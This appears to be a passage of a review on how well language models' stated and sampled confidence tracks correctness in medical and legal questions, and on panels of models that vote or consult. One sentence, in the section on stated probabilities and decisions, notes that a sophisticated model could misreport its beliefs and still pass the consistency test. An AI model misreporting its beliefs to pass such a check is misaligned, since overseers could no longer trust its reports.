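P(True), a method that takes less compute, prompts the model with its own answer and the question of whether that answer is true or false. The belief estimate is the probability of the reply "True".

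### Stated confidence and token probabilities

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, so their stated confidence is nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The spread of the same models' token probabilities is a much better guide.

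Larger models do better, though not consistently. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score. Two models beat the human tester, but several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states suitably low confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. More reasoning effort generally helped, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

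The benefit of reasoning also appears in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026). On the LifeEval test, five reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, averaged a score of 54% and a stated confidence of 54%. Their calibration error was about 4 points. Ordinary chat models scored 53% but stated 67% confidence, with a calibration error of 15 points. The two groups contain different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference.

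A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whose answer it appears to be. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were consistently more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was near zero when the answer was presented as the user's and as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's own. Presenting an answer as someone else's may therefore help when asking a model to check it, although the models' confidence in general did not clearly separate right answers from wrong ones.

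A model's ideal confidence also depends on when it is asked, because before working on a question it can only estimate its chance of solving it. If it succeeds in seven attempts out of ten, its confidence should be 70% before it starts, but after a particular attempt it should be 100% or 0%, depending on whether its answer is correct. *CALIBER* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give both estimates, each with its own target. On a mathematics test, this cut calibration error by 52.5% compared with the best method that asks only once.

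### Diagnosis as information accumulates

In early medical comparisons, agreement among a model's repeated answers was a better sign of correctness than other confidence signals. On open-ended patient cases, agreement across 15 of GPT-4's answers reached an AUROC of 79 for diagnosis and 71 for choosing a treatment, and nearly every signal did better on diagnosis. Measuring the answers' similarity numerically gave the best ranking, but the scores clustered between 0.8 and 1, so they were poor probabilities. Having GPT-4 count the matching answers ranked them slightly less well but gave better-calibrated figures. Stated confidence was too high throughout, but it ranked answers better in newer models than in older ones.

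These tests gave the model the whole case at once, whereas a real patient's first sentence rarely contains enough for a diagnosis. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) therefore revealed 583 cases in six steps, from a single sentence or exchange up to the full record. The cases came from DDXPlus (synthetic patients), MedQA (medical licensing exams, with the answer options removed) and MediTOD (doctor–patient dialogues). The study tested 27 confidence methods on Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1. Ten of the methods use token probabilities, thirteen compare samples of the model's output, and four ask the model about its own answer.

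Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line as the models received more information, so confidence should have risen too. GPT-4.1's stated confidence did, and the correlation between its average confidence and average accuracy was at least 0.98 on all three sets. But each correlation is based on only six pairs of averages, and confidence that rose only from 95% to 98% could produce the same figure. AUROC is a harder test because it compares individual diagnoses instead of averages. The table gives AUROC for the methods that Ren and colleagues list as the best of each kind, and for their own method, MedConf.

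| Model and cases | Token probability | Agreement | Stated confidence | MedConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, DDXPlus | 59 | 65 | 67 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1, MediTOD | 56 | 63 | 64 | 69 |
| Llama 3.1, MedQA | 77 | 69 | 64 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1, DDXPlus | – | 62 | 68 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1, MediTOD | – | 59 | 63 | 67 |
| GPT-4.1, MedQA | – | 67 | 64 | 69 |

Stated confidence scores higher than agreement on the consultations but lower on the exam cases. Even these modest scores overstate how well the existing methods would do in practice, because a clinic would have to choose one before knowing which would work. For example, the token method that scored 77 on Llama's exam cases scored 50 on its DDXPlus cases, which is no better than guessing.

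Ren and colleagues trace the failures to features of medical language and data. In one wrong diagnosis, "anticholinergic toxicity", the first token, "Ant", was very uncertain. Once the model had written it, the remaining fragments of the word were almost certain, so the average token probability came to 0.75. Agreement fails when a model has learned to favour common conditions. A fever alone could mean flu, a cold or pneumonia, but such a model may answer "flu" nearly every time. Stated confidence was unstable when the researchers added one or two reworded repetitions of things the patient had already said. It varied by 48% of its average value for a typical case, compared with 24% for agreement and 15% for average token probability.

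AUROC also penalises justified low confidence when a guess happens to be right. For example, a model might correctly diagnose food poisoning from stomach pain and fever, but low confidence would be sensible because the same symptoms fit appendicitis.

MedConf is designed to measure whether the information about a patient is sufficient for a diagnosis. The model makes a provisional diagnosis, retrieves 15 passages about that disease and turns them into a list of expected symptoms, each with a level of importance. It then marks each symptom as supported by the patient's account, missing from it or contradicted by it, and states a confidence based on these marks. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, the model gave appendicitis a confidence of 30 out of 100 because decisive symptoms were missing.

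MedConf was also tested in simulated consultations, where the model kept asking questions until its confidence passed a threshold. With average token probability as the confidence signal, the model stopped after about 5 utterances and was right 24% of the time. With agreement, it stopped after 18 utterances and was right 30% of the time, and with stated confidence, it stopped after 25 and was right 36% of the time. MedConf reached the same 36% after 18 utterances. A poorly chosen signal can therefore make the diagnosis worse, because the model stops asking too soon. The evidence for MedConf is still preliminary because the same team built the method and the test, the patients were virtual, and the paper gives two different AUROCs (72 and 77) for what appears to be the same experiment with Llama 3.1.

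Models that reason at length are still overconfident. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* tested models on clinical problems where familiar patterns lead to the wrong answer. Agreement was too high even in the best-performing models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and smaller models were more overconfident. Confidence can also depend on facts about the patient that should make no difference. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, found that mentioning a patient's sexual orientation or religion distorted both accuracy and confidence on medical questions.

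### When repeated samples agree on a wrong answer

The 265,000 samples in Ding's audit came from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who each drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models at a temperature of 1. Many participants ran the same questions with their own prompts, so Ding could check whether an error recurred when the wording changed.

Agreement among a model's samples was always higher, on average, for right answers, but the relationship was weak, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. It was weakest for GPT-4.1, the largest model, on the graduate science questions of GPQA. At least 80% of its samples agreed on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong, which amounts to more than a third of all questions. The error rate at this level of agreement varied with the model and the prompt. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, it was between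 36% and 43%, depending on the batch, and a prompt to reason step by step lowered it from 39% to 28% in a direct comparison.

More samples would not have exposed many of these errors. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who ran it. Part of its consistency came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same on only 56%, and that of GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. Both models also chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. Shuffling the options between samples looks like an easy precaution, since some of the false agreement would then show up as disagreement.

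The other signals were not clearly better. On 50 questions, the rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), and differences that small could easily be due to chance. A score that averaged the signals' rankings had a calibration error of 13 points, compared with 30 for agreement alone. This suggests that the signals contain partly different information, but 50 questions are too few to be sure.

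A smaller check on Anthropic's Claude models found a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement across its samples on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. When the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 reached 80% agreement, only 20% of its answers were wrong. The check used 48 questions with ten samples per question, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The 48% error rate is probably somewhat too high, because Ding counted unreadable answers as wrong and found that a minority of the questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key. The participants also did not record which version of each model they used, but in a repeat with known versions, GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than the smaller model did and was no more accurate. The main audit includes no models trained to reason at length and no medical or legal questions. It shows that a model can agree with itself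 often and still be wrong often, but a hospital or law firm would need to measure the error rate for its own model and questions.

Agreement is more useful for reducing computation. Ding calculates that if sampling stops as soon as a consensus forms, the system needs 60% fewer samples on average and makes no more errors.

### Whether stated probabilities match decisions

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on the probabilities they state. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model to decide whether to diagnose the condition in that patient, rule it out or defer.

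Nobody knows how a model weighs a missed disease against a false alarm, so neither diagnosing the disease nor ruling it out is obviously inconsistent with a stated probability of 30%. Yamin and colleagues therefore use two conditions that should hold for any fixed set of weights. The first is that the model's decision should reveal nothing about the patient's health beyond what the stated probability does. Suppose a model states 30% for 100 patients, 30 of whom are ill, and diagnoses the disease in 40 of the 100. If 12 of those 40 are ill, the rate is 30% in both groups and the decision adds nothing. If 18 of the 40 are ill, the rates are 45% among the patients it diagnosed and 20% among the others, so the decisions reflect information that the stated probability leaves out.

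The second condition is that the model should become more likely to diagnose the disease as its stated probability rises. Yamin and colleagues prove that such a test can establish nothing beyond these two conditions. When both hold, the model's choices look exactly like those of a roughly rational agent with the stated beliefs. This would not prove that the model has those beliefs, and a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

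The experiments used four diagnostic tasks, each with 200 patients and five repetitions. Two used real records, one to diagnose structural heart disease from electrocardiograms and the other to diagnose diabetes. The other two used a paediatrics expert's statistical models of feverish children and crying infants. To measure the gap, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability alone and then from the probability together with the decision. A larger improvement meant that the stated probability had left out more information.

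On average, using the decision reduced the squared prediction error by 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, 5.1% for DeepSeek-R1, 6.2% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout. A formal test detected some missing information in all 16 combinations of model and task. Recalibration did not supply it, as expected, because rescaling a number cannot add information to it.

Yamin and colleagues call the gap small for the strongest models. That is fair for the averages, but the gap was much larger for heart disease, where the decision reduced the error by 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and by 22% for DeepSeek-R1. The models did better on the second condition. Decisions clearly moved in the right direction in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly violated the condition in only one, Llama 4 Scout on fever.

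Stated probabilities are hard to dismiss as meaningless given this result and Smolin and Wilder's finding that one stated probability captured most of what could be predicted about the best models' choices. But a model's stated probabilities can still contradict one another. A patient's overall risk should equal the average of the risks with and without some further feature, weighted by how likely the patient is to have that feature. The models broke this rule by more than a simple statistical baseline did, and those that did well on the decision test did not reliably do well on this one. A clinician who asks a model for a risk may therefore get an estimate that is consistent with the model's recommendation but inconsistent with its other estimates.

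### Confidence on legal questions

Measurements in law are fewer, and they test different things. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) used CaseHOLD, a set of passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, and the model must choose which of five statements describes what that case decided.

Demir compared models that write text with decision models, which are built on language models but return only a probability for each option. One decision model matched the 88% accuracy of the best text-writing model on CaseHOLD at about 1/55 of the cost. Decision models' probabilities still need checking, because other evaluations that Demir cites found that these models often overstate the probability of their top choice and that their calibration changes with the wording of a question.

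Predicting a court's decision is a different task, because the facts may leave the outcome open. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the facts of 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked how likely the court was to have found a violation. Their AUROCs were 83 and 85, while a simple word-counting program scored 84. These figures measure how well violations were ranked above non-violations, so they are not comparable with the medical AUROCs. The language models' calibration errors were 16 and 21 points. Some of this error may come from the sample, in which half the cases were violations, compared with about 90% in the full set.

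Saka, who works at a legal AI company, also had the models score each paragraph of the facts and combined the scores. Averaging them gave calibration errors of 16 and 13 points. A pipeline that included multiplying odds raised the error to 46 points for both models. Saka attributes the increase to the pipeline's prior of 90%, which was wrong for a balanced sample. Treating the paragraphs as independent evidence may have made the result worse, because a case has 20 or more paragraphs that often describe the same events.

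A model's estimated confidence can also match its accuracy by coincidence. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) estimated the confidence of seven models, five of them reasoning models, from their token probabilities, their internal activity and the consistency of repeated samples. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, the model QwQ-32B was right 82% of the time, and the three estimates averaged 74%, 77% and 81%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, it was right 11% of the time, but the estimates still averaged 61%, 82% and 70%. The estimates measure how settled each step of the reasoning is, and a model can take very settled steps towards a wrong answer. The close match on LegalBench is therefore weak evidence that the estimates would reveal errors in other legal work.

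*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three consumer chatbots on 60 established cases in Indian contract law. The chatbots received the facts of each case, without names or other identifying details, and gave a verdict and a confidence from 1 to 10. ChatGPT gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or 10 in four cases, Perplexity in nine and Meta AI in 19. The prompt told the chatbots to answer as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict, which may have raised their confidence.

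Ten of the disputes involved a 2018 amendment that made it easier to get a court to make someone carry out a contract. ChatGPT was right on seven of these, Perplexity on six and Meta AI on five, although all three did well on older, settled rules. John and colleagues suspect that the many judgments from before the amendment outweigh the newer law in the models' training, much as an old treatment guideline might outweigh its replacement. They could not test this from outside the chatbots. Perplexity searches the web before it answers and was still right only six times, so access to current sources evidently did not fully solve the problem.

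## Experiments on panels of models that answer separately

Sampling one model repeatedly rarely exposes an error that it makes every time, but another model or a person might catch it. In the experiments below, several models and sometimes physicians answer the same questions without reading one another's answers, and software combines the answers.

A panel of five models produced better lists of possible diagnoses than any of its members, while a panel of 15 models did worse on Colombian law than its best member. These results seem much less contradictory when both panels have to give a single answer.

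### Combining ranked lists of diagnoses

The Human Diagnosis Project runs an online platform where physicians diagnose short written cases. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 of these cases, for which physicians had submitted 40,762 diagnoses or ranked lists of diagnoses. They gave the same cases to five models from 2023 and early 2024 and asked each to rank its five most likely diagnoses.

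To match diagnoses worded in different ways, the researchers converted each one to a code in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical terms that groups synonyms under one code. The software standardised spelling, plurals and abbreviations, then looked for an entry with exactly the same set of words. It found one for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the rest, it represented the meaning of each phrase as a list of numbers and chose the closest catalogue entry. On phrases that already had an exact match, this second method picked the same code 99.4% of the time. Those phrases are nearly identical to catalogue entries, so the error rate on phrases without an exact match could be much higher.

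Each diagnosis then receives points from every list that includes it. A first place earns one point, a second place half a point and a third place a third of a point, multiplied by the weight of whoever wrote the list. If $w_j$ is the weight of member $j$ and $r_{j,d}$ is the rank that this member gave to diagnosis $d$, the total is

$$S_d = \sum_j \frac{w_j}{r_{j,d}}$$

One case describes a 40-year-old woman with chest pain, cough and fever, and mentions recent construction in Ohio. Suppose the right diagnosis is histoplasmosis, a lung infection caused by a fungus that lives in soil. A model with a weight of 1 lists pneumonia, pulmonary embolism and histoplasmosis, in that order. A physician with a weight of 0.7 puts histoplasmosis first. Pneumonia gets 1 point and histoplasmosis gets 0.33 + 0.7 = 1.03, so histoplasmosis leads the combined list even though the model ranked it third. If the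 physician had put asthma first, asthma would have received 0.7 points and pneumonia would have led.

The weights come from cases with known answers. Every member starts at 1, and after each training case the weight changes by

$$\Delta w_j = s_j\,\frac{n - \sum_i s_i}{n}$$

where $n$ is the size of the panel and $s_j$ is 1 if member $j$ was right and 0 otherwise. In a panel of five, a model that is the only one to find the diagnosis gains 0.8. If four models find it, each gains 0.2, and if all five do, nobody gains anything. The rule therefore rewards members for being right when others fail, which matters when errors are correlated. The researchers learned the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested the panels on the rest. All physicians shared one weight, because many of them had diagnosed only a few cases.

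*Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (Zöller, Kurvers and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, gives exact figures for every combination of models. The table shows how often the right diagnosis was ranked first, in the top three and in the top five.

| Model or panel | First | First three | First five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.7% | 61.8% | 65.0% |
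| GPT-4 | 44.4% | 58.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 40.8% | 51.9% | 55.4% |
| Mistral Large | 38.7% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 23.1% | 39.2% | 44.8% |
| Claude 3 and Llama 2 | 48.7% | 61.7% | 66.9% |
| Claude 3 and GPT-4 | 48.7% | 64.5% | 69.8% |
| All five | 48.2% | 65.5% | 71.8% |

The full panel included the right diagnosis in its top five more often than Claude 3 did, by 6.8 percentage points, but ranked it first slightly less often. The best of the 26 possible panels ranked the right diagnosis first in 48.8% of cases, practically the same as Claude 3 alone. A list of five has room for a diagnosis that only one or two models found. The panel is therefore more useful to a physician who wants a list of possibilities than to someone who wants one answer.

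The size of the gain also depends on whether the panel is compared with the average single model or the best one. *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) reported that panels of three models had the right diagnosis in their top five in 75.3% of cases, compared with an average of 59.0% for single models of differing quality. In the table above, the single models average 57.0%, so the full panel leads the average model by 14.8 points but the best one by less than half that. The smaller gain is the relevant one for a clinic that knows which model is best.

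### What a physician adds

Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, and the five-model panel outperformed 85% of physicians on the cases they had solved. Adding one physician's list still improved every model and the five-model panel. A group of physicians gained more from adding one of the two best models than from adding another physician, and even Llama 2, which was worse than the average physician, generally helped a little.

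Zöller and colleagues explain this by comparing the cases that each side missed. Each model left the right diagnosis off its list in 34% to 54% of cases. A single physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those, usually in first place. For the best model, a physician could therefore supply a missing diagnosis in about one in ten of all cases. Groups of five physicians listed 55% to 65% of the diagnoses that a model had missed. When such a group missed the diagnosis, a model listed it only 17% to 32% of the time.

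A physician also contributes wrong diagnoses, but these do little harm because they seldom match the model's wrong diagnoses. Models agreed with one another more than with physicians, and the difference was especially large when both were wrong. Right diagnoses therefore receive points from several lists under one code, while many wrong ones, like asthma in the example, are scattered over a catalogue of more than 83,000 disorders. This advantage does not seem to require a senior physician. Medical students were less accurate on average, but panels that combined students with models outperformed individual physicians and some groups of physicians.

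The benefit in a real clinic is probably smaller. Editors chose the cases partly for their teaching value, so the set may include few very common or very difficult ones, and the researchers regard their gains as an upper bound. Newer models may also leave less for a physician to add. Most importantly for trust, software combined the lists afterwards, so no physician saw the panel's list or had to decide whether to believe it.

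Asking several physicians about every patient would also be expensive. Zöller and colleagues suggest asking a second physician only when the first disagrees with the panel of models or is unsure. This is a form of deferral, but it would miss cases where the first physician is confident but makes the same error as the panel.

### A vote on Colombian law

Manrique and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The models had no internet access, so they relied on what they had learned in training. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 90.5% right, and Command R did worst, with 57.7%. A majority vote in which every model counted equally was right 84.3% of the time.

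Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models. Their average accuracy was about 75%, so someone who would otherwise pick a model at random would gain almost 10 points by using the vote. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. As with the diagnoses, the panel compares well with its average member and less well with its best.

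The vote was wrong on about 48 questions. On about 43 of these, at least one model chose the right answer but was outvoted, and on the other five, every model was wrong. Manrique and colleagues emphasize that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and write that the collective "knows" the answer. The figure is much weaker evidence than it seems, because if 15 people guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions.

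Chen tested models on the same 79 graduate science questions with and without multiple-choice options. With the options, the models never all failed on the same question. Without them, all the models failed on ten questions (12.7%), and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. Five models graded the free answers, so those figures are less certain than the multiple-choice ones. Patients and clients do not usually supply four possible answers, so a panel's results on multiple-choice tests are likely to understate how often all its members fail together.

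The right answer lost the vote because the wrong votes were concentrated on one option. On average, models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Some of this agreement may be automatic, depending on how the researchers calculated it. If only one model fails, the agreement is 100%. If two fail and choose at random among three wrong options, the most popular one gets 67% of their votes on average. But chance cannot easily explain why a single wrong option repeatedly won a vote among 15 models.

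More votes of the same kind would not have solved the problem, as the hardest questions show. Of the ten questions that the fewest models got right, two depended on an administrative resolution that the researchers had not supplied, and one concerned a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. Two others had "both" or "none" as the right answer, and models tended to choose a concrete option instead. Another was faulty, with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". A panel needs the missing resolution or the new ruling to answer the first three, and someone has to correct the faulty question.

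### Why the results differ

The two panels differed most in what counted as success. The Colombian panel had to choose one option, while the medical panel's clearest gain came from being able to list five diagnoses. When the medical panel had to name only one, it did no better than its best model, as with the Colombian panel.

The best Colombian model also had a large lead over most of the others. Mehrabi, Haeri Boroujeni and Razi (2026), in *From Talking Words to Sharing Thoughts*, work out when weaker models drag down a strong one. Suppose a model that is right with probability $p$ votes with two models that are each right with probability $q$. If errors are independent and the panel succeeds only when at least two members are right, the panel is less accurate than the strong model alone when

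$$q < \frac{p - \sqrt{p(1-p)}}{2p-1}$$

For a strong model with an accuracy of 90.5%, the threshold is 75.5%. Nine of the other 14 models in the Colombian test fell below it. The formula slightly overstates the threshold for questions with four options, because it counts a three-way split as an error. Shared errors can lower the panel's accuracy further. If the two weaker models always gave the same answer, they would outvote the strong one every time they disagreed with it, and the panel would be only as accurate as they are.

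A panel's majority vote is often less accurate than its best member. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 current models and compared each trio's majority vote with its best member. The vote was worse by 10 points on average on MMLU-Pro and by 2 points on a mix of easier tests. Panels did better when their members were closer in quality. Chen chose six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% and compared panels of them with repeated samples from the best model. With three answers each, the mixed panel was ahead by 2.7 points on average. The error correlation was 0.42 between its members, compared with 0.80 between samples from the single model. On a mathematics test, where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

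Learned weights explain only part of the difference between the medical and Colombian results. In the medical study, panels generally outperformed individual models and physicians even when every member had the same weight. In the Colombian test, weights based on accuracy would probably not have corrected the vote. The formula of Ai and colleagues for models with independent errors would give Gemini 3.1 Pro a weight of about 3.3 and Command R about 1.4. Gemini's share of the total would rise from 7% to 10%, still far too little to overcome an error shared by most of the panel. The medical study's rule, which gives more weight to models that are right when others are wrong, might work better, but Manrique and colleagues report only a vote with equal weights.

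The Colombian panel also had no human members. Lawyers might plausibly have made different errors from the models and so split up the concentrated wrong votes, as physicians did in the medical study, but the medical result does not prove this for law. Wrong answers also have far less room to scatter among four options than among thousands of diseases.

### Combining probabilities instead of votes

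A vote doesn't account for how strongly each model favours its answer. Suppose one model gives option X a probability of 90%, while two others give it 45% and 40% and give option Y slightly higher probabilities. Y wins the vote by two to one, but the average probability of X is 58%.

Mehrabi and colleagues combine such probabilities from small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including models specialised in medicine, law and finance. If the models choose the same option, the software merges their probabilities straight away. If they disagree, it first makes the probabilities less extreme, because those of an almost certain model would otherwise barely change. It then repeatedly adjusts each model's probabilities based on the others'. The probabilities change less for a model with high confidence and a good record on the subject. A weighted average gives the final answer. The models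 answer only once, so the extra step takes less than a millisecond.

The table shows the results on MedMCQA, a large set of medical exam questions.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 55.2% |
| Majority vote | 57.5% |
| Most trusted model for each question | 59.2% |
| Best rival method, in which models exchange text | 60.0% |
| Full method of Mehrabi and colleagues | 62.8% |

The gain over the best single model is 7.6 points, but probably only about 3.6 of those come from combining. The software uses past accuracy to choose the most trusted model for each question, and this choice alone scores 4 points more than any single model. Either different models are best in different medical subjects, or the single models were tested under slightly different conditions. The biomedical model was not an obvious choice for the leading role, since it scored only 47.0%, eight points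 below a general model of similar size.

Much of the method's complexity also seems unnecessary. A simpler version, which relied mainly on the gap in probability between each model's top two options and on the model's past accuracy, scored 62.3%. A hospital trying this approach could start with that version. It would still need access to the models' probabilities and a record of their accuracy on similar questions. Gains among small models may not carry over to strong ones.

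### Choosing the members for each question

Kruse, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, choose which of four open models to use for each case. They ask every model a yes-or-no question ten times and use the share of "yes" answers as that model's probability of "yes". In one version, the software starts with the most confident model and adds others in order of confidence. It stops when adding another would increase disagreement too much, then averages the selected models' probabilities.

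Kruse and colleagues tested this by having the models predict from hospital records whether a patient would stay at least three days, stay at least seven days or die in hospital. The table gives AUROC and, for the selection method, shows the best of four versions.

| Prediction | Best single model | Majority vote | Plain average | Selected subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay of three days or more | 57.8 | 54.0 | 53.9 | 61.5 |
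| Stay of seven days or more | 59.1 | 57.4 | 58.4 | 61.7 |
| Death in hospital | 68.0 | 58.7 | 59.5 | 59.8 |

Selection improved the figures for length of stay, but they are still not far above guessing. One model's token probabilities predicted deaths much better than any panel did.

Kruse and colleagues say that selection also improves calibration, but their hospital results do not consistently support this. For stays of seven days or more, the calibration error was about 35 points with selection and 3 points with a plain average. For three-day stays, the plain average again had the lower calibration error (7 points against at least 12) but a much worse Brier score (0.41 against 0.28). The plain average's 7-point error and 0.41 Brier score are hard to reconcile, because nearly calibrated probabilities should not have a Brier score much worse than 0.25.

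A rule that starts with the most confident model can also easily include one that is confidently wrong. In a test on general knowledge, one of the four models ranked true and false answers much worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 29. The panel's AUROC was 57.6 when the software could choose from all four models, and it rose to 69.5 when the researchers removed the outlier by hand. Using a few hundred questions with known answers to find and remove a bad model beforehand may help more than a clever selection rule.

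The most ambitious form of selection picks one model for each question. On a mix of standard tests, Chen's best single model was right 92.3% of the time, and a perfect choice among 15 models for each question would have been right 96.7% of the time. A simple program trained to make that choice achieved about 9% of the possible gain, which is within the range of chance. Two programs that were more elaborate did worse than using the best model every time. Chen also gave GPT-5-mini a description of each model's strengths and asked it to choose, and for every question it picked the model that was best overall. When strong models disagree, it is apparently hard to predict from a question's wording which one will be right.

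### How much models' errors overlap

All these methods depend on how often members fail together, and measurements of this vary with what counts as an error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula for effective votes, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with about 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

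This comparison may overstate the difference between models and humans. If an unlikely event happens, everyone who called it unlikely is wrong in the same direction, so some correlation between forecasting errors is unavoidable. The human figures also come from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions.

When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the correlations between models are lower, but the models still often fail together. In Kohli's test of nine judges, the mean correlation was 0.39, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of these joint mistakes, the models reported a contradiction between two sentences where there was none. This suggests that the models share a bias towards one answer, and not only that some items were hard. Such a bias is easier to correct than scattered gaps in knowledge,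 provided someone has checked enough answers to notice it.

Models can also give the same wrong answer, which creates a shared-error floor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. With three wrong options, random choices would match a third of the time. Two closely related Llama models matched 97% of the time. Models agreed more on their errors when they had the same developer, the same basic design or a similar size. More accurate models also agreed more, which may be because they mostly fail on questions that are misleading or have a faulty answer key, where they all choose the same wrong option.

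Using models from different developers again seems to help only a little. On MMLU-Pro, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.40 between models from the same family and 0.38 between models from different families. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more similar to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. However, that comparison includes correct answers, so two accurate models will look similar even if their errors differ.

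Individual pairs vary much more than these averages. Gorbett and colleagues found that the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, depending on the pair and the test. Anyone building a panel would therefore do better to measure how often its models err on the same questions from the field than to rely on brand names.

Gorbett and colleagues also tried to find the shared errors. They trained a classifier on the internal activity of two models to rank the claims both had accepted by how likely they were to be false. Of the 10% it ranked most likely to be false, 31% to 48% were false, depending on the test, compared with 5% to 18% of a random selection. Classifiers trained only to tell true claims from false ones ranked the agreed claims even better, so finding shared errors does not require a signal specific to them. Such rankings could help a clinic or law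 firm decide which unanimous answers to check first. But the first classifier's AUROC fell from 82 on familiar kinds of claims to about 65 on unfamiliar ones, so a clinic or firm would need checked examples from its own work to use it.

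## Experiments on models that consult one another

On about 43 of the Colombian law questions, at least one model gave the right answer but a wrong answer won the vote. Discussion might correct some of these errors, because one model's response can include an exception or a decisive symptom that the other responses omit. It could also do harm if models simply adopt the majority answer. Most of the detailed evidence is medical and suggests that this is common, though discussion has helped on some tasks.

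### A consultation in five steps

Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, adapted a procedure from MedAgents, an earlier system in which copies of one model play medical specialists. It works as follows:

1. The model names three specialists who are relevant to the question, such as a cardiologist, a nephrologist and a general practitioner.
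2. Three copies of the model, one in each role, analyse the question separately and answer it. These answers are the first votes.
3. Another copy acts as coordinator and summarises the three analyses in a report of three to five sentences.
4. Each specialist receives the report and the opening of its own analysis, then keeps or changes its answer. These answers are the second votes.
5. A last copy, in the role of senior physician, receives the three positions and picks one option.

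The whole procedure takes nine calls to the model. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues ran it with three open models on 1,272 MedQA exam questions and 2,000 questions from VM14K, a Vietnamese medical test. All have four options. The researchers recorded the votes before and after consultation, so they could compare how well agreement in each round indicated whether the same final answer was right.

| Test and model | Unanimous votes, before → after | Accuracy of unanimous answers | AUROC of agreement |
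|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Qwen3-32B | 81% → 97% | 90% → 85% | 69 → 54 |
| MedQA, Llama-3.3-70B | 90% → 96% | 94% → 92% | 68 → 57 |
| MedQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 56% → 84% | 80% → 71% | 67 → 57 |
| VM14K, Qwen3-32B | 72% → 95% | 80% → 73% | 65 → 54 |
| VM14K, Llama-3.3-70B | 79% → 91% | 76% → 72% | 63 → 55 |
| VM14K, Llama-3.1-8B | 41% → 65% | 64% → 54% | 62 → 56 |

In every case, unanimity became more common and less reliable. The AUROC of agreement fell from 62–69 to 54–57, where 50 is guessing.

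Suppose a clinic used Qwen3-32B on 1,000 questions like those in MedQA and sent the 200 with the least agreement to a physician. If it measured agreement by the first votes, about 82 of the 800 answers it kept would be wrong (10.2%). With the second votes, about 124 would be wrong (15.5%), not much better than the 134 expected if it sent 200 questions at random. The first votes are unanimous on 81% of questions, so every question with a split vote goes to the physician. The second votes are unanimous on 97%, so the clinic has to choose most of the 200 at random from the questions with unanimous votes.

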